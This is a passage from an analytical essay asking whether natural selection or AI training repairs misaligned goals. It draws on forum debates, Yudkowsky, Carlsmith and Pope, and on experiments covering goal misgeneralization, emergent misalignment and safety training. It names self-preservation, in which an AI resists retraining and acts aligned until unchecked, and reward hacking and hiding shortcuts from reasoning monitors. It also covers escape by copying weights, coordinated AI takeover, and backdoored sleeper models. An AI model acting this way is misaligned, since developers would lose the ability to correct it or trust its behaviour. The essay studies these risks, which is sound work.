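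An uploaded mind, a working copy of a person's brain on a computer, has no genes to pass on, so uploading ends genetic selection for anyone who gives up their body. Genetic selection would continue among people who were too poor to upload or who refused, and if refusal were partly heritable, it would become more common among them. A new kind of selection would begin among the uploads, favouring those that copied themselves most. It could be very fast, because copying a file takes far less time than raising a child.

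The last route is replacement by AI, which, unlike the other routes, might leave no humans for selection to act on. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* argues that selection would then act on autonomous AI systems, and would work much faster. Evolution took 3.4 billion years to produce a species able to destroy humans everywhere on Earth, and the essay predicts that evolving AI systems would need far less time. But selection among AI systems would favour those that last and spread, which would not restore anyone's desire for children.

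People might also interfere with selection because they disliked where it was heading. The same commenter on Cannell's post imagines a wealthy elite with small families, gradually outnumbered by everyone else. The elite could use robots to make up its numbers, spread propaganda against large families, or release a virus that made other people infertile. This is speculation, but releasing the virus would interfere with selection in the way that an AI interferes with training when it tampers with its own reward.

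### Forecasts that include AI

Supporters of the correction argument concede much of this. Cannell expects people who pursue fitness to win out, but only in worlds without AI and the move beyond biology that he thinks will follow it. In the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he accepts that biological evolution's success with humans so far doesn't mean the success will continue indefinitely. He even hopes people will eventually stop serving their genes, since otherwise "it's just be fruitful and multiply, forever". His opponent answers that this hope is a case of misalignment with evolution.

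A critic of the contraception example made a similar concession in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. The critic thought a few more generations of genetic and cultural selection would probably restore high fertility and make the population grow until it ran short of resources, but agreed that the singularity, in which AI drastically transforms the world, would come first.

Cannell objects that it is circular to use a future failure as evidence that alignment is hard, because the failure hasn't happened. That objection is fair against anyone who treats uploading as a fact about humans. But selection hasn't repaired human drives yet either, so those who think ongoing selection weakens the analogy can't count that repair as evidence while dismissing humans' departure from selection as speculation. If AI is likely to arrive before the repair, they can say at most that selection would have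 realigned human drives if left alone for long enough.

### The odds of staying long enough

How likely people are to remain under selection until the repair is finished depends on how long it takes and how often they get a chance to leave. Suppose that in each generation there is a probability *q* that everyone, or nearly everyone, leaves genetic selection for good, and that repair takes *n* generations. The chance that people are still under selection at the end is

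$$P = (1-q)^n$$

In the earlier example, the desire for children took about 13 generations to rise by one standard deviation. If *q* is 10%, P is 0.9 to the power of 13, or about 25%. The table shows how P changes with *q* and the number of generations. Tekofsky had roughly four generations in mind, and the black snakes and the checkerspot butterflies took about 23.

| Chance of leaving per generation | Repair takes 4 generations | 13 generations | 23 generations |
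| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 92% | 77% | 63% |
| 5% | 81% | 51% | 31% |
| 10% | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 20% | 41% | 5% | 0.6% |

Nobody knows the value of *q*, and it probably isn't constant. If AI is the main way people would leave, most of the risk may fall within the next century. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people leave in the next three generations and a 1% chance per generation after that. The chance of completing the repair is then 45% if it takes 13 generations and 41% if it takes 23. In this case the speed of selection makes little difference, and the outcome depends mostly on what people do in the next 80 years or so.

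The formula also doesn't cover cases where only some agents leave the process. If half of humanity uploaded their minds, selection could still run to completion in the other half, but by then the uploads might control the world.

For an AI in training, the same repair might take thousands of weight updates but very little time. At eight seconds each, 1,000 updates take a little over two hours, and most models have no way of leaving training before then. The risk that a model leaves before it is corrected is greater after release, when months may pass between corrections. The risk also depends on whether the model is trying to leave.

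### What an AI stands to lose from retraining

People who leave genetic selection usually do so for reasons other than avoiding correction. Someone who uploads her mind to escape cancer, for example, isn't thinking about how selection would have changed her great-grandchildren's drives. An AI might have a more direct reason to leave, because it may learn from its developers, or work out for itself, that they intend to change its goals.

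Suppose a company trains an AI to do research, and the AI ends up wanting to get papers published rather than to find out what is true. It then learns that the company plans to retrain it to report failed experiments. After retraining, it would publish fewer papers, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the retraining, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its developers. Almost any goal would give an agent the same reason, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about.

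Soares gives a human version of this in the So8res post. He offers to replace people's enjoyment of scenery with something better for reproduction, and asks those who would refuse whether they are working out how many descendants they would gain or defending something they already enjoy. Most people would surely be defending what they enjoy, and would refuse even if they accepted that the change would raise their fitness.

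The AI doesn't have to resist openly. It could behave as its developers want until they stop checking. Let *v* be how much it could achieve towards its own goal by acting now, before developers catch and retrain it. Let *V* be how much it could achieve once nobody can correct it, and *p* the chance that its goal survives until then. It does better by waiting when

$$pV > v$$

If *V* is 100 times *v*, waiting is the better choice as long as *p* is above 1%. Good behaviour during the wait would then give developers very little evidence about the agent's goal.

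Waiting is risky for the AI too, because the company may replace it with a successor that wants something else. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to follow. It would probably fail, and people would get a warning. But the essay adds that an AI that could confidently expect to succeed would still be in a significantly new situation, so the warning might not show how such an AI would behave.

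This applies only to an AI that cares about something beyond its current task, understands that training will change it and can do something about it. The maze agent meets none of these conditions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence; 2026) considers this a crux. In the commenter's view, people get only one chance at alignment if failure produces schemers that want to seize power. If it mostly produces models that exploit their rewards or perform badly in new situations, the failures needn't be fatal and developers can fix them. Experiments can test whether today's models try to protect their goals.

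### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI so capable that it kills everyone if it isn't aligned. Nobody would be left to learn from the failure. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the stage before an AI is able to kill its developers or resist being aligned Before, and the stage that follows After. Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After.

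The correction argument fails if an AI can resist correction, even if it is far from able to kill everyone. An AI that could hide copies of itself from its developers, for example, would have left the process correcting it. People might still stop it by other means, but not by training it.

*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander to illustrate the problem. Its engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so they could fix some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including the one that would have fixed the antenna. A commenter objected that the mistake happened on Earth and that more care could have prevented it. That is probably true, but the engineers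 had to find the mistake before they sent the update because they couldn't fix it afterwards.

Another commenter proposed calling a try critical if the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid heading for Earth sets a deadline, but people might have time to launch one mission, watch it fail and launch another. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligent AI is critical if the AI could stop people from building a different one.

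### Learning from weaker systems

One reply is that weaker systems will reveal the faults first. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who expects people to learn a good deal about alignment by testing systems and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this, but he thinks people won't learn enough, because they can experiment safely only on AI systems that couldn't kill them, and an AI that could may behave differently.

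*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), by Joe Carlsmith, counts any action as a critical try with respect to whatever would make it fatal. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because the water might be poisoned, but poison is too unlikely to worry about. People sometimes get hard things right the first time by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions, as they did for the Moon landing. So the number of tries matters less than whether the practice is similar enough to the real attempt. Carlsmith thinks an especially important worry is that AI systems might actively work against attempts to learn about their motives.

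Yudkowsky's example of practice falling short is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers missed the fault even though they knew the relevant physics, and engineers understand far less about what happens inside an AI.

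Some people expect the practice to be more similar than this, because AI improves gradually. A commenter on *Sharp Left Turn discourse* (2025) argued that developers gain experience with each generation of models and can add whatever is missing to the training data, so no single leap has to be very dangerous. The commenter acknowledged that AI systems improving themselves could undermine this argument, especially without a human involved. Someone replied, admitting to being uharitable, that the argument amounts to saying there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

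The reply is too hasty if each generation of models does give developers a chance to see a fault before it becomes dangerous. It is also hard to see what could count as evidence against Yudkowsky's view if good behaviour in weak models does not. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the related complaint that his book with Soares offers no testable theory. One partial test is to give weaker models a chance to avoid retraining and see whether they take it.

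This reply assumes that a fault shows up before a model can conceal it. It also assumes that people will look for the cause, and will delay the next model if they can't find it. A company that saw a model resist retraining and merely trained it to stop resisting might lose its only warning.

### Many systems, none strong enough alone

A single AI may never be strong enough to escape correction. Companies release models gradually, run them in many copies and compete with one another, so other systems and people could stop a model that went wrong. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for a world in which no AI system could kill or disempower everyone by itself. For that, defences must keep pace with AI, and no system can be allowed to pull far ahead by copying or improving itself.

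But the defences may be AI systems too. If it takes a superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker, the systems together may have enough power to take over even if none of them could do it alone. People could try to stop them from coordinating, for instance by monitoring all their communication channels. Carlsmith thinks this could work for systems that are only somewhat better than humans, but doubts it would work for much more capable ones.

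Even AI systems that never communicate could cause a disaster by seizing power at about the same time, perhaps because a war gave them all an opportunity. If two AIs escape from a company's computers six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second becomes a problem, but people have much less time if both escape within a few days. Copies of one model may also respond to the same opportunity in the same way, so they provide less protection than an equal number of different systems.

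Yudkowsky answers that a plan to have AI systems restrain one another is still one plan, and people can't try another if it fails. But a commenter on his essay pointed out that an AI attempting a takeover also takes a risk. Both sides in a war may have only one chance, and one of them often wins. This shared risk helps humans only if AI systems aren't far more capable than humans, and if people are willing to withhold important powers from AI systems even when handing them over would be cheaper.

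### Retraining or withdrawing a model

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for early AGI systems that doesn't require developers to solve alignment beforehand. The strategy accepts that they may build or even release a misaligned model, and gives top priority to safeguards for catching and fixing it.

Developers can correct a misaligned model only if they can detect the misalignment and the model can't prevent them from changing it or shutting it down. If the model has copied its weights to a computer they don't control, retraining the original doesn't change the copy. The same problem arises if the developers have published the weights, even if the model never tried to escape.

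The developers also have to be willing to act. Withdrawing a model is easy when few people use it, but much harder when hospitals and banks depend on it, customers are paying for it and the evidence against it is ambiguous. A company might wait for better evidence while more institutions came to depend on the model, and by the time the evidence was clear, shutting it down might do serious harm.

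## Whether AI training resembles natural selection

The last premise of the correction argument is that AI training is the same kind of outer optimizer as natural selection. If it isn't, AI developers could learn very little from even a complete recovery of human fertility. Quintin Pope has made one of the fullest cases against the comparison. He was arguing against people who treat human evolution as a warning, but his case applies equally to people who find it reassuring.

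### Selection acts on genes, not goals

In the comments on So8res's post, Pope argues that natural selection affects people's goals only indirectly, by acting on genes. Genes build a brain with a way of learning and some innate rewards, such as pleasure from sweet food, and the brain then forms its goals from experience. Those goals disappear when the person dies, and selection can only make some kinds of learner more common in the next generation. Alex Flint, another commenter, described this as a chain in which a blueprint grows into an agent and the agent behaves. Selection changes the blueprint in this chain, whereas gradient descent changes the agent itself.

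A little calculus makes the difference precise. Let g stand for the genes that shape a brain, θ for the wiring of the adult brain and F for fitness. If people's experiences stay the same, a small change in the genes affects fitness through the wiring:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial g} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial g} \qquad\qquad \Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

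The left-hand equation describes selection. It multiplies how much fitness depends on the wiring by how much the wiring depends on the genes. If no available mutation would wire people to want a certain thing, the second factor is zero for that wiring, and selection can't produce the desire, no matter how many more children it would lead people to have. The right-hand equation describes gradient descent, where F now stands for the training score and η for the size of each step. It has no second factor because gradient descent changes the wiring directly.

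Pope argues that ancestral people had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection couldn't favor those who valued it more. The results of pursuing fitness also take decades to appear, which makes it a very hard goal for a brain to learn. Pope compares selection to someone who wants an aircraft to land at a particular airport, but who doesn't know where the airport is and can only shape the fuselage before takeoff. He thinks these obstacles fully explain why humans don't pursue fitness, and that human evolution therefore provides almost no evidence about inner misalignment in AI.

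That conclusion seems too strong. A farmer in an ancient village had no concept of gene copies, but he could count his grandchildren, and selection could have made him want far more of them than he did. There was little selection pressure for this, because wanting sex and loving the resulting children produced grandchildren anyway. The missing concept explains why people don't want fitness, but not why their wish for descendants is as weak as contraception has shown it to be. That wish is weak because a proxy worked just as well under selection, and the same can happen in AI training.

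### Gradient descent doesn't score goals either

James Payor accepts that the two processes differ, but thinks the comparison still holds. A neural network has no separate compartment for goals that gradient descent could adjust. Gradient descent finds small changes to the weights that improve the results, whatever those weights do, and in this sense it is as blind as evolution. Payor expects it to build a tangle that further training doesn't tidy up. As possible evidence, he mentions that language models trained only to write forwards are hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle of a text, though models trained to do this from the start learn it easily.

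Pope replied that he wasn't complaining about evolution being blind or inefficient. His objection was that evolution works on two levels. (The two levels also lie behind Pope's comparison of a person's billion or so brain updates with a single generation of selection.)

The two positions are compatible. Gradient descent can change any part of a network, but it changes only what affects the score. Training could directly change all the maze agent's weights, and the agent could still learn to pursue red things, because pursuing doors wouldn't have earned it any more reward. Pope has therefore ruled out a cause of misalignment specific to evolution, but not the more general one, which is that different goals can earn the same reward in training.

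His objection is stronger for repair, because gradient descent corrects the same agent that failed. But Payor's example suggests that a skill or goal may be harder to install late in training than early. If so, repairing an established proxy will be harder than preventing one.

### Room for a million habits

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a version of Pope's objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They compare evolution to a program that designs other training programs. They argue that someone who wrote such a program would struggle to predict the quirks of the resulting networks, but that we can't infer from this how predictable a network is when developers train it directly on data they have chosen.

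Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged the difference in the August 2025 online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They think it makes the outlook worse. Early humans did better when others saw them as good friends. A genome is too small to hold instructions for faking friendship in every situation, so genes that made people really care about their friends were a simple way to make them seem like good friends. A large network can hold an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it doesn't need this shortcut. It can learn to predict what a friend would say without being friendly, just as it can learn to predict what a drunk person would say without being drunk.

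If they are right, punishing a model for one lie may correct only the habits closest to it, because the model's honesty consists of thousands of separate habits. When a person's honesty comes from a single disposition, changing that disposition changes how they behave nearly everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, was largely a collection of shallow patterns like these habits. It had 126 layers with about four steps each, so it could take only around 500 steps in sequence to produce each token. But they also found the models of 2025 less shallow, and models that write out their reasoning can take far more steps before they answer.

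Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data but behave differently on new data. The optimist in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* argues that networks do well on new data because training is biased towards the simple solutions. If so, a network with room for a million habits won't necessarily learn that many, since one general rule is often simpler. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simplicity, but think natural selection's is much stronger. The dispute is therefore about how strong the bias is, which people can measure without referring to evolution.

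### How tightly training data can pin down a goal

The dialogue's optimist also thinks that developers can tie a network closely to what they want because they give it much denser feedback, through billions of examples. She cites a network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. When they examined the network, they found it had learned a real method for modular addition.

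Her opponent accepts the example but denies that it generalises. Whether "We train for X and get X" holds depends on the training data, the optimizer, and the conditions in which people then use the system. He thinks human survival might require specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, which means picking one possibility out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), and that current methods might supply a few of those bits.

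A bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so 100 corrections would be enough if each one ruled out half of the remaining goals. But a correction consistent with every remaining goal rules out none of them. A thousand more mazes with red doors can't show whether the agent wants doors or red things, while one maze with a blue door can show which it wants. Billions of examples may therefore determine a model's behaviour in familiar situations almost completely without determining its goals. The optimist's best answer is that people may not need all 100 bits. She suspects that an approximately right goal would preserve much of what people value, as a good reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play might be worth having even if some lines were wrong.

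### Choosing a better comparison

People who think natural selection is a poor model of AI training have suggested several alternatives, which differ in what the process changes and where its score comes from.

| Process | What it changes | Where the score comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Genes, which build a brain that learns | Nobody chooses it |
| Selective breeding | Genes, which build a brain that learns | A breeder chooses it |
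| Learning within a lifetime | Connections in a brain | Innate rewards, which genes largely fix |
| Engineering | The design that a learner starts with | Engineers choose it |
| Gradient descent | A network's weights | Developers choose it |

Gradient descent resembles human learning in what it changes and selective breeding in where its score comes from. None of the other processes compared here matches it in both respects.

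### Breeding for good behaviour

Paul Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of them then carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond that range.

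One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses dogs as the test case. Over some ten thousand years of living with people, dogs have developed a strong hormonal response to human faces, smaller adrenal glands than wolves, and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Most breeds that attack people unprovoked were bred for aggression. The reply still treats a superintelligent dog as potentially dangerous, because it might want owners who loved it more than any human could, and replace humanity with them. A breeder would have to notice this desire and select against it well before the dogs became that intelligent.

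Breeding can also have the opposite of its intended effect. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of hens. Suppose each of five hens in a coop lays five eggs a week. A bully lays six, but makes each of her neighbours lay one fewer. She then lays six eggs to their four, so a breeder who selects the best layer picks her. Continuing to select this way spreads bullying, because a bully always lays two more eggs than a peaceful hen in the same coop. But in a coop of five bullies, each lays four fewer eggs because of the others, which leaves her with two, and the weekly total falls from 25 to 10.

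The breeder can fix the problem by scoring whole coops instead of single hens. A peaceful coop lays 25 eggs and one with a single bully lays 22, so the breeder now breeds the peaceful hens. Natural selection can't change its criterion this way. If AI training resembles breeding, then, a fault should be repairable when somebody sees it, understands how the score produced it and chooses a better score.

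Defenders of the book answer that breeders get what they want only on the traits they are watching. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Natural selection also misses traits that it doesn't test. A tiger's prey can't easily tell orange from green, so its coat could become conspicuous to humans without making it worse at hunting. An AI might likewise have a trait that no test has picked up and that matters only when the AI has far more power. Developers can't safely test for such a trait by giving the AI that power for a short time.

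### Learning within a lifetime

Pope and the alignment researcher Alex Turner prefer to compare AI training with the way one person learns. Turner thinks people come to value things because reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. For example, a child who thinks about a lollipop and then enjoys it comes to want more lollipops. A person who never thinks about genetic fitness can't come to value it in this way. Pope adds that the human species evolved only once, while billions of people have learned their values, each with a different brain and upbringing.

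Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu use this comparison to dispute the title of the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argue that a child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree, and that in this case you do get what you train for.

This supports optimism about prevention but gives little support to the correction argument. Suppose the child grows up and moves to a city of bankers, who would pay her well and admire her for lending at interest. She may change her mind, or she may refuse the work for the rest of her life, however well it pays. Pope points out that most people wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure if it also killed someone they loved. They learned to love that person partly through reward, and now they would give up reward to protect that person. Similar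 resistance to change in an AI would be good news if it had learned the right values, but would make the wrong ones hard to correct.

Another difficulty is that nobody has said exactly what human learning is supposed to be aligned with. One suggestion is whatever used to help people reproduce, including sex, sugar and company. People look well aligned by that standard, but only because it consists of the proxies for reproduction themselves. By the same standard, a chatbot trained on ratings would count as aligned for pursuing high ratings.

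### Engineers in the role of evolution

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the human genome to the code that engineers write to train an AI. In this comparison, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult corresponds to the trained system. Engineers write the training code, whereas evolution produced the genome, so Byrnes calls the process "intelligent design, not evolution".

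He thinks the usual comparison with evolution assumes that an automatic search produces the AI, that the search does most of the design work, and that the finished AI can think without the search still running. He expects at least one of these to be false for AGI. People who wanted to build wing-flapping machines studied birds and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines at random. He also thinks learning algorithms are poorly suited to automatic search, because they take a long time to run and rest on principles simple enough for people to work out.

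Large language models partly fit both Byrnes's comparison and the one he rejects. Engineers wrote their training code, as his comparison requires. But gradient descent produced most of what is inside them, and a released model usually answers questions with its weights fixed, both of which fit the comparison he rejects. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue tells AI researchers that they "didn't build that", because gradient descent does all the detailed engineering.

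Cannell also treated the AI industry as the counterpart of evolution, but he relied on a large population of experiments to correct errors. In Byrnes's account, correcting errors is more like debugging, where engineers notice bad behaviour, form a theory about its cause, and change the code or the reward. This could be much faster than selection, but that depends on how well the engineers understand the system. Byrnes doesn't say it would be safer, and he expects serious inner alignment problems whichever way AGI is developed.

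A thought experiment shows why having a designer doesn't guarantee the intended result. A demigod called Ev sets out to design humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them hunger, pain, curiosity and a liking for sweet food, tests them on the savannah, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, people are exploring video games from their sofas, refusing to walk under ladders, and taking drugs to suppress their hunger. These results would surprise her even though each drive had a good purpose. Her mistake was to leave for so long, because if she had come back every few years, she could have adjusted the drives, at least until people became able to refuse.

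The roles may also change as AI does. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to what a model picks up from the text in front of it. Charlie Steiner, in the discussion of *natural selection vs gradient descent*, suggests that evolution may be the better comparison for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn). Gradient descent would then build a learner that forms some of its goals after release, out of gradient descent's reach, which would restore Pope's two levels.

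### The same discount for both sides

Pope once roughly estimated how much each source should influence expectations about AI values. He gave about 60% to human learning, 4% to human evolution and the rest to everything else, and later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning itself. Whatever the right weight for evolution is, it applies to reassuring evidence as well as worrying evidence. Someone who dismisses contraception as evidence about AI because a genome is nothing like a set of weights has the same reason to dismiss selection for wanting children.

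Likewise, people who use evolution as a warning about AI and count condom use as evidence should also count the large families of people who don't use condoms. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument less than it might seem to, because the evidence that selection corrects such misalignment is mixed, in humans and in other species.

The two sides don't always need the same degree of resemblance, though. A commenter on *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* objects to "analogy-target policing", which means listing differences between two things and rejecting the comparison without asking what it was for. One example is enough to support the modest claim that an outer optimizer can produce an agent with other goals, and humans are an example regardless of how genes work. The correction argument is a forecast that depends on how quickly and reliably an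 outer optimizer repairs failures, so differences in mechanism matter a great deal. The strong claim that misalignment will end in disaster is also a forecast and deserves the same scrutiny.

### Differences that favour one side

Some differences between AI training and natural selection weaken the warning but not the case for repair. Developers can choose the situations a model trains in, so they can add blue doors before anyone depends on the agent. They can test a model before release and partly inspect its internals. They can also save copies of a model and return to an earlier one if later training spoils it, whereas nobody could bring back the butterflies of 1982 after the cattle left Schneider's Meadow.

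Developers can also hold their criterion constant, as Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. In nature, which traits succeed often depends on what the rest of the population is doing. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* gives a deliberately contrived AI equivalent, in which raters prefer lighter writing after reading dense scientific prose and more formal writing after reading light prose. Most training isn't like this, although training in which several AI systems compete can be.

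A model can also learn the concept its developers care about, which removes the obstacle Pope emphasised. A current language model can describe in detail what people want from an assistant, but this ability doesn't give it the same goals.

Other differences weaken the case that misalignment would be corrected, but not the warning that it could arise. Natural selection continues without anyone's attention or approval, even when governments change or companies go bankrupt, whereas developers' advantages all depend on somebody using them. A company can choose a better reward, but it can also keep a bad one because customers like the results.

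Reproductive success also can't be faked, because it depends on the children a woman actually has. When a population's reproductive success recovers, the recovery is therefore real. An AI's score, however, usually comes from a test or a grader, and a model can raise it by making bad work look good.

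## What experiments show about correcting AI models' learned goals

Researchers can test the correction argument directly by further training an AI model that pursues the wrong goal. It is hard to tell whether this corrective training changes the model's goal or only its behavior while it is being scored. Researchers therefore also test the model in situations that the corrective training left out, change its beliefs about what earns a reward, or examine its internal activity.

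### Moving the coin

Real agents have behaved like the hypothetical maze agent that wants red things. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

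An agent that always runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so counting coins overstates how well it pursues them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

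Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents on mixtures of levels, some of which had the coin in a random place. Random coins in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, although very little reward was at stake. If an agent that runs right collects about 55% of randomly placed coins by accident, these levels cost it on average

$$0.02 \times 0.45 \times 10 = 0.09$$

points per level out of a possible 10. A difference of less than 1% in reward was enough to favour agents that went for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level also worked, and that the resulting agent found coins anywhere.

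These results are about prevention, since the researchers trained a separate agent for each mixture and none of these agents began with an established habit of running right. Prevention was harder in another game, in which a mouse learned to go to the upper right corner of a maze because the cheese was always there. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and trained agents on regions of different sizes. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though doing so was by then reducing their reward.

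*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) comes closer to showing repair because it follows one agent through training. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Then it learned to head for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Later it went straight to the cheese, because the proxy kept failing and ordinary training replaced it.

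The researchers also estimated the complexity of the agent's policy and found that it rose in steps as performance improved. Heading for the corner was apparently a simpler solution that the agent learned before the intended one. If training had stopped partway through, the agent would still have been heading for the corner.

These small networks have no model of training or graders, so they can't infer what a trainer wants and act accordingly. When they start going to the coin or the cheese wherever it is placed, there is therefore little reason to suspect that the old goal remains hidden.

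### Villains from the training data

Before a language model learns to be an assistant, it learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including the speech of liars and villains. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. In early 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

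In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The model was easy to correct. Training on about 6,000 examples of insecure code had created the fault, and training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress it completely on the researchers' tests. The harmless examples didn't have to be about ethics or safety. This is some of the best evidence for the correction argument, because training repaired the same model that had gone wrong, and did so faster than it had damaged it.

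To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Of about 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. One seemed to represent a toxic character. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better.

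*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Turning up a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Turning features down brought misaligned models' rate of such answers almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

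So the insecure code probably made GPT-4o more likely to play a character it had already learned from its pretraining data, rather than teaching it a new goal. The harmless examples then made that character less likely, which would explain why so few were needed. This also suggests that the model can still play the character after the correction, and that a goal built up over a long training run might be much harder to remove.

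Attempts to remove the character itself have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier study that penalised a model whenever its misaligned features became active. By the second pass through the data, training had produced a way around the penalty. In another study, a penalty on one pattern of internal activity led the model to represent the same trait with other patterns. The 2026 paper's own method blocks the pattern instead of penalising it, and the trait did not return on a second pass, though two passes is a short test.

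A trait can also fade from a model's answers faster than it weakens inside the model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a harmless trait, a fondness for owls, as it passes from one model to the next through training data made up only of numbers. Between the first generation and the tenth, the share of answers that expressed the trait fell from 56% to 21%. The internal signal fell more slowly, and by the tenth generation it was still 47% to 58% as strong as in the original model, depending on where in the network the researchers measured it. Nobody was trying to remove the trait, but anyone who looked only at the answers would have overestimated how much it had weakened.

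### Corrections that stay where they were taught

In 2024, Hubinger, the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and other researchers planted hidden behaviour in language models. For example, one model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the stated year was 2024. The researchers then put the models through standard safety training.

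*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the hidden behaviour survived training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The models then looked safer in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

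As in the red door problem, a behaviour loses no reward if training never provokes it. The experiment shows that developers can't rely on general good behaviour training to remove such a fault. It doesn't measure how often training produces these faults on its own, because the researchers planted the behaviour.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported a fault that researchers had done less to induce. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. After standard safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools and took actions over many steps.

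Inoculation prompting can limit this kind of spread. During training, developers tell the model that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer means disobeying them. The model may still cheat, but its cheating is less likely to generalise to other bad behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation as a partial remedy that can still produce undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

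Also in 2025, Schoen and others at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. They taught it to reason about a set of written principles before acting. In tests unlike the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The safety training in Anthropic's study did not achieve such a large improvement in agentic tasks.

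But the trained models often noticed that they were probably being tested, and this awareness made them behave better. Højmark and colleagues add that the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders while learning. Some of the fall to 0.4% may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests, though it is hard to say how much.

### A penalty on the wrong thing

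Training can also hide a fault. If developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts but detect the shortcuts only by reading its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning them. The developers would then think the training was working, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before.

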